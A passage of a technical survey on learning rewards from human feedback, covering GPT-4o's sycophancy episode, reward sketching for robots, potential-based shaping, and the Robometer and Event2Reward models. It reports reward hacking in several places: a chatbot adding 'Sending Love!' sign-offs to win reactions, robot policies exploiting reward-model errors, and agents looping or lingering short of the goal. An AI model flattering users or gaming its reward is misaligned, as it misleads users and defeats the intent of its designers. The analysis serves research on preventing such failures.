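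OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

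Automated evaluations before launch looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs up and down, among other things, so this one partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched the model.

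OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

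The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a model that serves them worse. It is much weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes together and did not publish a test that removed only those ratings. The episode also does not show that comparisons would have been safer. OpenAI's user trials include side-by-side preferences, and someone choosing between two replies may pick the flattering one.

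*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment that Meta ran on its own chatbot. The researchers trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, and the researchers labelled every other reply as zero in the training data, although users can have many reasons for not reacting. Compared with no weight, a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%.

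Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight. The replies became more "positive and bubbly", and with too much weight on reactions the model learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so the model could earn reward by saying goodbye without giving a better answer. Nothing else differed between the versions, so the reward for approval must have caused these changes. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy itself, so their results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but do not show how much of GPT-4o's behaviour came from the thumbs ratings.

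## Reward sketching: drawing a curve of progress

In *reward sketching*, a person draws a curve over the video of an attempt, and its height at each moment shows how far the task has progressed. If the person instead gives the whole attempt a single rating, the learner has to work out which moments earned it. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues used such curves to train a real robot arm from camera images in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019; final version 2020).

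### What the annotator draws

The annotator sees the video above a graph, with time running from left to right. Moving the cursor sideways scrubs through the video, so the frame shown matches the cursor's position on the graph. The annotator draws a curve between 0 and 1 while moving back and forth, entering the green band at the top only for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal.

If the task is to stack a green block on a red one, the curve might rise to 0.3 as the gripper closes on the green block and to 0.7 as the block hovers over the red one. The curve enters the band when the block rests in place, and it falls if the robot drops the block.

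One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute in this way. An attempt in the main experiments lasted 20 seconds, or 200 steps, so a single sketch puts up to

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

pairs of frames in order. This is much less information than 19,900 separate comparisons would give. All the pairs come from one video and 200 numbers, neighbouring frames look almost the same, and one badly placed frame can spoil 199 pairs. The sketch also gives little information about whether this attempt got further than another one, except through the green band.

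### Why the order matters more than the height

Cabi and colleagues decided against training a reward model to predict the height of the sketched curve, because annotators agreed closely on which frames of an attempt were better but often disagreed on the overall scale. They give no figures for either. One annotator might draw reaching, grasping and lifting at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and another at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The order is the same, but a grasp in the first sketch is as high as a reach in the second. A model that had to match both sketches would learn something about who drew the curve.

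They therefore trained the model mainly on the order of frames within an attempt. Let r be the reward that the model predicts for a frame. Whenever the annotator drew frame b more than 0.2 above frame a, the pair has the loss

ranking loss = max(0, r(a) − r(b) + 0.1).

The loss is zero once the model scores b at least 0.1 above a. Suppose an annotator drew a at 0.3 and b at 0.7, and the model predicts 0.50 and 0.55. The order is right but the gap is too small, so the loss is 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.05. The loss would be the same if the annotator had drawn b at 0.6.

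Pairs that differ by 0.2 or less contribute nothing, which protects the model from small wobbles in the annotator's hand. If a curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 200 frames, 12,880 of the 19,900 pairs count.

A second loss gives different attempts a common reference point, namely success:

- if the annotator drew the frame above 0.85, the success loss is max(0, 0.9 − r)
- if the annotator drew it below 0.85, the success loss is max(0, r − 0.7).

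The total loss is the ranking loss plus 10 times the success loss, so mistakes about success are penalised most heavily. A frame in the green band with a prediction of 0.8 adds 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is 20 times the ranking loss in the example.

These losses don't determine the spacing of the lower rewards. For the frames drawn at 0.3 and 0.7, predictions of 0.1 and 0.2 have zero loss, and so do predictions of 0.1 and 0.65. The difference affects an agent that adds up its rewards, because staying at the second frame earns 0.2 per step in one case and 0.65 in the other. The annotator's curve indicates this spacing, but training discards it.

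Other researchers have used the heights directly. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a loss that takes the label at each step as the target, and a variant that treats all unlabelled frames as worth 0. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues also fitted the heights in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their contractors sketched reward curves for clips of an agent walking towards apples in a 3D world. They followed written rules for the height at each distance, but the values still varied from sketch to sketch. Rahtz and colleagues blame this mostly on the difficulty of judging distances, which was worse because the clips came from a learned simulator and were often blurry. Sketching was also slower than Cabi and colleagues' figure suggests, taking about 90 seconds for a clip of 50 frames.

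### Reusing everything the robot has recorded

Sketching is quick, but a robot needs far more experience than people can sketch. Cabi and colleagues used the reward model to label the rest:

1. A person steers the robot through the new task several times by remote control.
2. The system stores these recordings alongside all earlier ones, which include attempts at other tasks and random movement.
3. Annotators sketch a small selection of recordings, some of them from other tasks.
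4. The reward model trains on the sketches.
5. The model predicts a reward for every frame in the store, as if the robot had been attempting the new task all along.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the stored data alone, without moving the robot. This is called *offline* or batch reinforcement learning.
7. The robot runs the policy, the system stores the new recordings, and the cycle starts again from the sketches.

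The relabelling in line 5 allows one recording to be used for many tasks. A robot that picks up a green block and puts it back has failed at stacking, but the recording still shows a good grasp, and the stacking model assigns reward for the grasp.

Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking a green object on a red one, and 585 for lifting a cloth. The store for the first two tasks held about 37,900 episodes (193 hours) and the store for the cloth task about 36,500 (191 hours), so for each task people sketched about 2 to 3% as many episodes as the algorithm could use. One person sketching 200 frames a minute would need about 20 hours for the stacking episodes.

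### Lifting, stacking and plugging in a USB key

Cabi and colleagues tested the final policies on the real robot under three conditions. "Normal" tests used rectangular green blocks and large red objects near the centre of the basket. "Hard" tests used more varied objects, with smaller red ones in more varied places. "Unseen" tests used green objects that were not in the training data. The table gives success rates for the full method and for three versions with one thing changed:

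| Version | Lift: normal | Lift: hard | Lift: unseen | Stack: normal | Stack: hard | Stack: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| No recordings of random movement | 80% | 70% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Only recordings of the task itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ordinary value function | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The full method used a *distributional* value function, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of their average. The method lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 attempts.

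Each condition had only ten starting positions, so a difference of 10 percentage points represents a single attempt. The benefit of random movement is therefore uncertain. Recordings of other tasks were clearly necessary, because without them the policies almost always failed, even though the remaining data was closer to the robot's task.

All four versions used the same learned reward. The experiment is good evidence for relabelling old recordings, but it doesn't show that sketches are better than another kind of feedback. Rahtz and colleagues also tested an alternative in which people only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral. Agents trained on sketches ate two of the three apples on average, while those trained on the labels ate barely one. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so there were few "good" moments to learn from, whereas a sketch also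 rewards getting closer to an apple. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the sketch-trained agents also received a hand-written bonus for eating apples.

In another experiment, Cabi and colleagues trained a robot to insert a USB key into a computer, without using any stored recordings. People gave 100 demonstrations and sketched a reward curve for each. The policy then trained on the robot while an annotator watched and added about 65 more sketches. The success rate, averaged over three runs, passed 80% within 8 hours.

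### False high rewards

Early policies often exploited mistakes in the reward model, which gave high rewards to unwanted behaviour, usually because the sketches had not covered enough situations. Cabi and colleagues call these mistakes "delusions". To correct one, an annotator sketched some of the episodes in which it appeared, drawing a low curve where the model had predicted a high one. The researchers then retrained the reward model with the new sketches and trained a new policy on the corrected rewards. Two or three rounds were usually enough for each task.

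The stacking policies improved over these rounds. A typical early policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the next tried to stack it, and the third succeeded. Each round also added data, so the improvement did not come from the corrected rewards alone.

Christiano and colleagues had found the same remedy for agents that learn from comparisons, which is to keep labelling the agent's behaviour. With offline training, people correct the reward after training one policy and before training the next. A flaw in the reward can therefore shape a whole policy and go unnoticed until someone runs that policy on a real robot.

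### Paying for the level or for the change

Once there is a curve of progress, the agent's reward can be the *level* of progress at each step or its *change* from one step to the next. Cabi and colleagues used the level. The choice can decide whether the agent finishes the task, as two attempts of five steps show:

| Attempt | Progress at each step | Sum of levels | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
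| Finishes the task | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Gets close quickly, then stops | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

An agent that stops before finishing gets more total reward than one that finishes if the reward is the curve's level, because it spends longer at a high level. Rewarding the change in level instead favours the agent that finishes, because only the overall rise counts.

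The level is less of a problem if the attempt continues after success. If the finished stack stays in place, the first agent collects 1.0 per step from then on and the second collects 0.8. Their totals are equal after seven steps, and the first agent is ahead from the eighth. Cabi and colleagues' lifting and stacking episodes ran for 200 steps unless the robot had to stop for safety, so a robot that finished early had plenty of time to benefit.

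If success ends the attempt, however, an agent rewarded at each step for its current level of progress collects the most reward by staying just short of the goal. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, therefore avoids rewarding the level of progress. A bulb that is in its socket stays there, so the robot could keep collecting reward for it until time ran out instead of finishing the job.

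The problem is even more awkward in the apple task, because an apple disappears when the agent eats it and the curve drops to zero at the moment of success. Rahtz and colleagues realised that the agent would earn the most reward by walking up to an apple and staying there. They added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had eaten an apple. But the agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the prediction fell, and then looked back and did it again.

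Paying for the change removes the incentive to wait. If p is progress, the rewards add up to

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p₀,

because everything in the middle cancels. It also removes the incentive to go round in circles, provided that the agent loses as much by going back as it gains by going forward. In a well-known case from 1998, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles, like the robot whose friendly trainer praises every step towards the door.

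Discounting brings part of the problem back. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot moves from 0.4 to 0.8 and back again. It gains 0.4 at once and loses 0.4 one step later, when the loss counts for only 0.36, so it is 0.04 better off. For an attempt that never ends, the discounted sum of changes is

−p₀ + (1 − γ)(p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …).

The part in the second bracket is the discounted sum of levels. With discounting, rewarding the change is therefore the same as rewarding the level on a smaller scale, so the agent again has a reason to linger. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic trap" for cases where an agent pursues rewards for intermediate steps at the expense of the task. They avoid it with a small correction that dates from 1999.

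### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer starts with a *potential* Φ, which can be any function that gives a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

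If progress is the potential, this is the change in progress with the new value discounted. Over an attempt of T steps, the extra rewards have the discounted sum

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

so the route in between makes no difference. In the loop from 0.4 to 0.8 and back, the robot now receives 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32 and then 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.8) = −0.396, a total of −0.076. If it stays at 0.4 for both steps, it also receives −0.076 in total, so it gains nothing from the loop. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps of a loop may still earn a positive reward, and it is only the sum that the agent cannot raise by looping.

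Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other extra reward for moving between states can make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the potential must be zero in every final state, so the agent has to give back its progress when the attempt ends. In the five-step example without discounting, the agent that finishes gains 0.8 and gives back 1.0, and the agent that stops short gains 0.6 and gives back 0.8. Both end up with −0.2, so a separate reward for success is needed to distinguish them.

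Rewarding the plain change in progress, which gave 0.8 and 0.6, is therefore not quite potential-based shaping, even without discounting. It makes the final level of progress a goal in itself. This is reasonable if the predictions are accurate, but it also rewards an agent for making the model wrongly predict 1.0 at the end. With strict shaping, a wrong curve can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. However, the designer then needs a reliable signal of success as well as the curve.

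*Tev* (2026), which sets long tasks for AI agents, deliberately leaves the final potential above zero. A failed attempt then earns up to λ for partial progress, while a successful one earns 1 + λ, so success always ranks higher. *Tev* describes this as safe because it can measure progress exactly, which a model trained on sketches cannot do.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict form on real robots. It adds the shaping term to a reward for success and sets the potential to zero at the end. After 30 minutes of training, robots trained with shaping succeeded in an average of 60.0% of attempts at three precise insertion tasks, compared with 23.3% for robots that received only the reward for success. On three other handling tasks, the figures were 90.0% and 66.7%. Shaping does not change the best policy, so the gain came from learning faster.

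The theorem doesn't guarantee such a gain. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that practical algorithms often fail to reach the best policy in a reasonable time, and that the shaping can affect which policy they reach in that time.

The ideal potential is V*, the value of each state under the best policy. The shaped reward for a step is then r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which on average equals the action's advantage. Knox and colleagues found that agents learn quickly from advantages. An annotator who draws progress well is in effect estimating V*, even without being asked about future rewards.

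### How far progress falls after a mistake

Annotators find progress hardest to draw when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot is putting a cup on a shelf and the cup slips back onto the table. The robot has lost progress, but it is unclear whether the curve should fall to 0.1 or 0.4. If the agent's reward is the change in progress, this choice sets the size of the penalty.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, replaced the drawing with a rule. Annotators mark where each part of the task begins and ends, and which stretches were clumsy or lost ground. They also record whether each part succeeded. The system then builds the curve:

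1. Each of the K parts of the task is worth 1/K.
2. Within a part, progress rises 20 times as fast during normal movement as during clumsy movement.
3. When the robot loses ground, for example by dropping a screw, progress on the current part falls to zero. Finished parts keep their credit.
4. When the robot tries again, progress on that part rises from zero.

In one recording, a robot assembling a toy aeroplane had finished six of nine parts and was inserting a screw. After about 8 seconds it dropped the screw, and the curve fell from 0.76 to 6/9, or 0.67. The robot then picked up a drill and took it to the empty hole. The curve stayed at 0.67 for 19 seconds, although the robot was busy, and reached 7/9 only after the robot had retrieved and inserted the screw.

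Twelve annotators tried this method and direct numerical scoring on 100 recordings. Direct scoring took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the results without changes. Marking parts and mistakes took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90%. Reviewers judged whether the annotator had followed the instructions. The study therefore shows that the marks are easier to get right, but it does not show that the resulting curves are more accurate.

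Cao and colleagues also used changes in predicted progress to decide which actions a robot should imitate. They took 12 successful attempts at each of two assembly tasks and gave less weight to actions that brought little or no progress. Rating whole attempts as good or bad could not have separated useful actions from useless ones, because every attempt had succeeded. The resulting policies succeeded 75% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% and 42% when all actions had equal weight. Each percentage comes from 12 test attempts, so the difference is three successes per task.

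Nie and colleagues record only that progress is lower just after the cup falls than it was before the fall or will be once the robot has recovered, so no one has to choose a number for the setback. The model learns these relations together with ordinary progress labels from smooth, successful attempts, and those labels fix the scale. This is close to Cabi and colleagues' ranking within an episode, but the annotator no longer has to draw the curve.

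### Tasks that have no clear progress

Sketching works when a person can look at two moments and tell which is further along. Cabi and colleagues name two kinds of task where this is hard. In cyclic tasks such as walking, the robot returns to the same posture with every stride, and no posture is closer to the end than another. In tasks where speed matters, a frame of a hand moving too fast can look the same as one of a hand moving at the right speed.

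Progress that is clear from a video may not be visible in a single frame. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes progress as a hidden state that depends on what has happened so far. If a robot has to press a button twice, the scene may look the same after the first press as it did before. The annotator knows the difference from watching the video, but Cabi and colleagues' reward model receives only the current moment, so it cannot reproduce the annotator's sketch. Later models often receive several frames.

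Long tasks are also hard to annotate. Rahtz and colleagues found that the annotator can either draw a separate curve for each stage, which leaves a jump between stages, or draw one curve for the whole task, which requires remembering everything the agent has done.

Progress is also partly a convention. In *Grana*, the user chooses the parts of a task and their order, and each part counts equally however long it takes. A robot that works in a different but equally good order may appear to make no progress. A curve of progress also does not show how the robot did the task. The robot that put the toast on the plate with its gripper instead of the spatula had completed the task, so a sketch of progress alone would reach the green band.

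Newer systems rely less on people to draw the curve. In *ARS* (2026), an AI agent draws it, checks it against the video and revises it. Robometer takes many of its progress labels from the time elapsed in successful demonstrations.

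## Robometer: progress labels and comparisons in one model

If an attempt succeeded, a computer can label its progress without an annotator. In a recording with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so a frame a quarter of the way through gets 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. Zhang and colleagues, in their July 2026 survey, call this the most common fully automatic way to make progress labels. Labelling this way takes almost no work, so a model can train on far more recordings than people could sketch curves for.

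### Where time-based labels go wrong

The label t/T assumes that a task advances at a constant rate. If a robot takes 20 seconds to stack a brick but waits from second 8 to second 14, the label rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while nothing moves. It rises by the same amount if the robot drops the brick at second 8 and has picked it up again by second 14. For a failed attempt, t/T is wrong because it labels the last frame 1, and nobody knows the correct value.

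Good demonstrations contain few pauses and drops, so a model can learn a reasonable average from them. But it sees almost no examples of falling progress, which becomes a problem when it judges a robot that is still learning. *Yuheng* (2026) reports that such training makes models too optimistic about attempts that stall or go backwards. If the reward is the change in progress, the robot may then earn reward for dropping the brick.

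Operators often keep recording after the task is done, so even a successful recording needs a little human attention. For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) watched ten recordings from each of their data sources and marked where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source. The task usually ended 80 to 95% of the way through the recording. If it ends at 80%, a frame 40% of the way through gets the label 0.5, and every frame after the end gets 1. They used no time-based labels from sources where the end point varied too much.

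### What Robometer receives and predicts

Robometer is a reward model for robots that combines time-based labels with comparisons between attempts. Comparisons let it learn from failures, since a success can be ranked above a failure even if nobody can say how far the failed attempt got.

Robometer's training data contains about 1.06 million videos with instructions, from 21 types of robot and from people. Roughly 80% are successful robot demonstrations, and 13% come from collections that mix successes and failures. There are fewer than a million separate attempts, because some recordings produce several entries. In one collection, 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 entries because each part of a task also counts as a separate task.

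Liang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, which is a network that takes both images and text. Robometer receives an instruction and one or two videos of eight frames each. It has three outputs:

- the progress at each frame of the first video
- whether the task is complete at each of those frames
- which of the two videos carries out the instruction better.

Progress at a frame depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so Robometer can score an attempt while the robot is still working. Both videos in a comparison have the same number of frames so that the model cannot use length as a clue to quality.

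A robot that learns from Robometer gets its reward from the progress output. The preference output affects that reward only indirectly, because learning to compare videos changes the network that all three outputs share.

### The three losses

Training minimises the sum of a progress loss, a success loss and a preference loss, with equal weights.

For progress, the model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability pᵢ for each. The label t/T becomes a target qᵢ, spread over the two nearest bins, and the loss for a frame is

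progress loss = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ.

If the label lies halfway between two bins, each bin has a target probability of 0.5. A model that gives each of them a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, and the lowest possible loss for this label is 0.69. The model produces a single number by averaging the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. Bins also let the output represent uncertainty. If it is unclear whether the gripper is holding the brick, the model can put some probability on 0.3 and some on 0.6.

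The success target is 1 once the task is complete and 0 before that. Completed frames are rare, so training gives them extra weight. Training also leaves out frames just before completion, which even a person might hesitate to label.

For a pair of videos, the preference loss is −ln P(the better video), the usual loss for comparisons. Robometer processes both videos together, so its prediction can depend directly on differences between them, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would score each video separately and compare the scores.

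### Three sources of pairs

Nobody had to compare videos by hand for Robometer. A program builds the pairs in three ways:

1. *Better against worse attempts.* It takes two attempts at the same task, such as a success and a failure, or two attempts with different scores for partial completion. A failed attempt gets no time-based labels.
2. *Wrong instructions.* It takes videos of two different tasks and keeps only one of the instructions. The video that matches the instruction is better, and the other gets a progress label of 0 throughout. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same collection, so the model cannot rely on the look of the room.
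3. *Rewound video.* It takes a clip from a successful demonstration and makes a copy that runs forwards and then partly backwards, for example frames 1 to 6 followed by 5, 4 and 3. The original is better, and the labels of the rewound frames fall.

Rewinding gives the model examples of falling progress without new data collection. But as Nie and colleagues object, it can only show situations that occurred in the demonstration. For example, a rewound video may show a brick returning to where it came from, but not rolling off the table as a real one might.

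The pairs, like a sketched curve, cover only how much of the task the robot did, while human preferences can also cover how it did it.

### How well Robometer ranks attempts

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer and competing models on several hundred new recordings from three universities, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. On one measure, the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful attempts, Robometer scored 0.94 and the best competitor, RoboReward, scored 0.88. This measure is a weak test, because a model that only counted frames would score 1.

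A more useful measure is *Kendall's τ*, a rank correlation. It takes pairs of attempts at the same task and checks whether the predicted progress at the end puts them in the right order, with failures lowest and full successes highest:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

If eight of ten pairs are in the right order and two are in the wrong order, τ is 0.6. Robometer scored 0.64 and the best version of RoboReward scored 0.50. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so most of the lead came from the larger data set. They also ran RoboReward on one frame at a time, which may have put it at a disadvantage because it was built to score whole attempts.

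To test what the preference loss contributes, they trained the model without it, with it but without failed attempts, and with both. The "gap" in the table is the average difference in final progress between successful and failed attempts.

| Training | Unseen simulated tasks: τ | Unseen simulated tasks: gap | New real scenes: τ | New real scenes: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
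| With preference loss, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preference loss and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

In new scenes, a model trained only on progress labels gave failed attempts a final progress estimate just 0.08 lower on average than successful ones. Adding the preference loss tripled this gap, even though all the training attempts had succeeded and the preference pairs could therefore come only from wrong instructions and rewound video.

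Rewinding was the most valuable source of pairs. Removing it lowered τ in the new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing wrong instructions lowered it to 0.56 and removing the worse attempts lowered it to 0.59. Replacing the joint comparison with a Bradley-Terry loss had a larger effect than removing any one source of pairs, lowering τ to 0.33.

### Training robots with Robometer

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to improve π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, by reinforcement learning on a real arm. The arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. After about 40 minutes of training, the policy's success rate had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

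Each of these rates comes from 20 test attempts. The reward models' outputs also determined when an attempt counted as a success and ended. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and rewarded the mistake. Robometer has a separate output for detecting success, so the experiment tests that output as well as the progress reward.

Robometer also helped robots learn from existing recordings, without further practice. On two tasks with a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations, offline reinforcement learning succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with those of the best alternative. Policies trained to imitate recordings selected by Robometer succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best competitor's selection.

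These comparisons involve the whole system. To check whether better ranking leads to faster learning, Liang and colleagues trained policies with the full and reduced versions of Robometer on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies trained with the full version learned fastest, and were two to four times as efficient as those trained with a reward for success alone. But two closing tasks are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

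Robometer has no tactile input, so it cannot directly measure whether a grip is firm. It uses eight frames per video and can miss a brief event in a long task. Its predictions also depend on how the user words the instruction. On a coffee-making task, they stagnated or sometimes fell when the instruction was short, but rose steadily when it spelled out the steps.

### Progress relations in place of preferences

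Event2Reward, the model that Nie and colleagues published in October 2026, also starts from time-based labels, but adds relations between moments of one attempt. Annotators mark four kinds of event, and each limits what the model may predict:

- during a stall, progress must stay within 0.02 of its earlier level
- if the robot makes no further progress, the prediction must not rise above the last level reached
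- after a loss that the robot never makes good, progress must be at least 0.1 lower than before
- during a loss that the robot later makes good, progress must be lower than both before the loss and after the recovery, usually by at least 0.1.

The loss is the square of any violation. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before a cup falls, 0.58 while it lies on the table and 0.55 after the robot lifts it again. The prediction for the fallen cup should be at most 0.45, so the loss is (0.58 − 0.45)² = 0.017.

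Nie and colleagues compared these relations with preferences in a controlled experiment. They used the same vision-language model as Robometer and first trained it on time-based labels from 2,000 successful simulated attempts. They then continued training it in several ways, taking both the preferences and the relations from the same 2,559 further attempts, which contained failures, stalls or setbacks. The resulting models provided shaping rewards for a robot arm learning four simulated tasks, with five runs per task.

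| Reward | Average success rate during learning | Success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| With progress from time-based labels | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| With progress from time-based labels and preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| With progress from relations only | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| With progress from time-based labels and relations | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Adding preferences made no difference, while adding relations nearly doubled the average success rate during learning. A version with the same mixture of videos as the last row but no relation loss averaged only 19.1%, so the gain must have come from the relations rather than the extra videos. Results varied a lot between runs, but the version with relations had the highest average on each of the four tasks.

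Training on relations alone failed because relations don't fix the scale of the predictions. The resulting model often put moments in the right order, but all its predictions lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so the shaping reward was almost zero.

The model trained with preferences picked the successful attempt in 95% of new pairs. But comparing whole attempts does not show when the robot lost progress, and shaping rewards changes in the model's prediction from one moment to the next. Suppose the robot drops a pot halfway through an attempt, and the prediction keeps rising for a few seconds before it falls. The final prediction is low, so the model correctly ranks the attempt as a failure, but the robot has still received reward for dropping the pot.

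This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nie and colleagues checked how often predictions were lower after a permanent loss than before it. This happened 42% of the time with time-based labels, 49% with preferences added and 54% with relations added. Preferences thus gave about half of the improvement on this measure but none of the improvement in learning. Even the best model's predictions failed to drop after nearly half of the losses.

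### Whether the two findings conflict

Liang and colleagues found that a preference loss helps, while Nie and colleagues found that it doesn't, but they measured different things. Robometer's ablation mostly tested whether the model ranks finished attempts correctly. The Event2Reward experiment tested how fast a policy learns from changes in predicted progress.

The pairs also differed, because Nie and colleagues compared only successes with failures and left out rewound video, which had contributed most to Robometer's ranking. Rewound clips have falling progress labels so, like relations, they teach the model something about when progress is lost. Robometer also trained on a million varied videos and had to judge new scenes, where wrong instructions and unfamiliar failures matter more. The models in the Event2Reward experiment trained on attempts at ten simulated tasks, and the policies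 then learned four of those tasks.

The results are therefore compatible. A preference loss makes a model better at judging which attempt succeeded, but comparisons of successes with failures are poor training data for a reward based on each change in progress. The two studies do disagree on whether better ranking leads to faster learning. Robometer's evidence that it does comes from two simulated tasks, and the Event2Reward experiment is a counterexample. Neither study compared Robometer's full set of pairs with relations on the same data.

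Nie and colleagues also compared the complete systems on 40 simulated tasks in four groups, after adapting both models to the same attempts. Event2Reward beat Robometer by 12 to 20 percentage points in every group, and in two groups Robometer did worse than a reward for success alone. Robometer did help on real robots. In the insertion tasks, policies trained with it succeeded in 37.8% of attempts, more than with success rewards alone but far fewer than with Event2Reward. Event2Reward also used a newer vision-language model and different training videos, so the choice of loss does not explain all of its lead over Robometer.

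### Scores, changes and corrected scores

Other robot reward models differ mainly in what they predict:

| Model | What it predicts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | A score from 1 to 5 for an attempt | Scored attempts, including successes with altered instructions or early cut-offs |
| VLAC | The change in progress between two images, from −1 to 1 | The time between the images |
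| TrustRoboReward | Scores from 1 to 5 and comparisons | A larger model, with its scores corrected to fit its comparisons |
| Robometer | Progress and success at each frame, and comparisons | Time, outcomes, wrong instructions and rewound video |
| Event2Reward | Progress at each frame | Time and marked events |

*RoboReward* (2026) turns successes into examples of failure by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. It also provides a benchmark with human-checked labels. On that benchmark, its larger model was the most accurate of 22, and more accurate models also led to better policies. Liang and colleagues found that a version of Robometer had an average error of 0.75 points on the same benchmark, compared with 0.85 for the RoboReward model of the same size and 0.67 for the larger one. Five-point scores work well for judging a finished attempt but give little guidance during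 one, since a robot can do a lot of useful work without moving from a 2 to a 3.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced VLAC, a model that compares an earlier image with a later one and uses the predicted change directly as reward. VLAC was trained on more than 3,000 hours of human video and about 1,200 hours of robot data. Predicting changes suits reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues point out that errors can build up when many small changes are added together. This may partly explain why VLAC ranked whole attempts poorly in Robometer's test, with a τ of 0.08.

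Scores and comparisons can also contradict each other. For *TrustRoboReward*, GPT-5-mini both scored and compared the videos from RoboReward, and in 20% of cases the attempt with the higher score lost the comparison. The researchers trusted the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible. Suppose four attempts, from worst to best according to the comparisons, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are in the wrong order, so both become their average, 2.5, which rounds up to 3, giving corrected scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5.

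The correction removes all such reversals from the training labels. A model trained on the corrected labels gave scores that agreed with its comparisons 72% of the time, up from 65% for a model trained on the uncorrected labels. The larger RoboReward model was still slightly better at scoring single attempts. The correction also depends on the comparisons being right, since it would change a correct score to match a wrong comparison.

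### Faithful estimates and useful rewards

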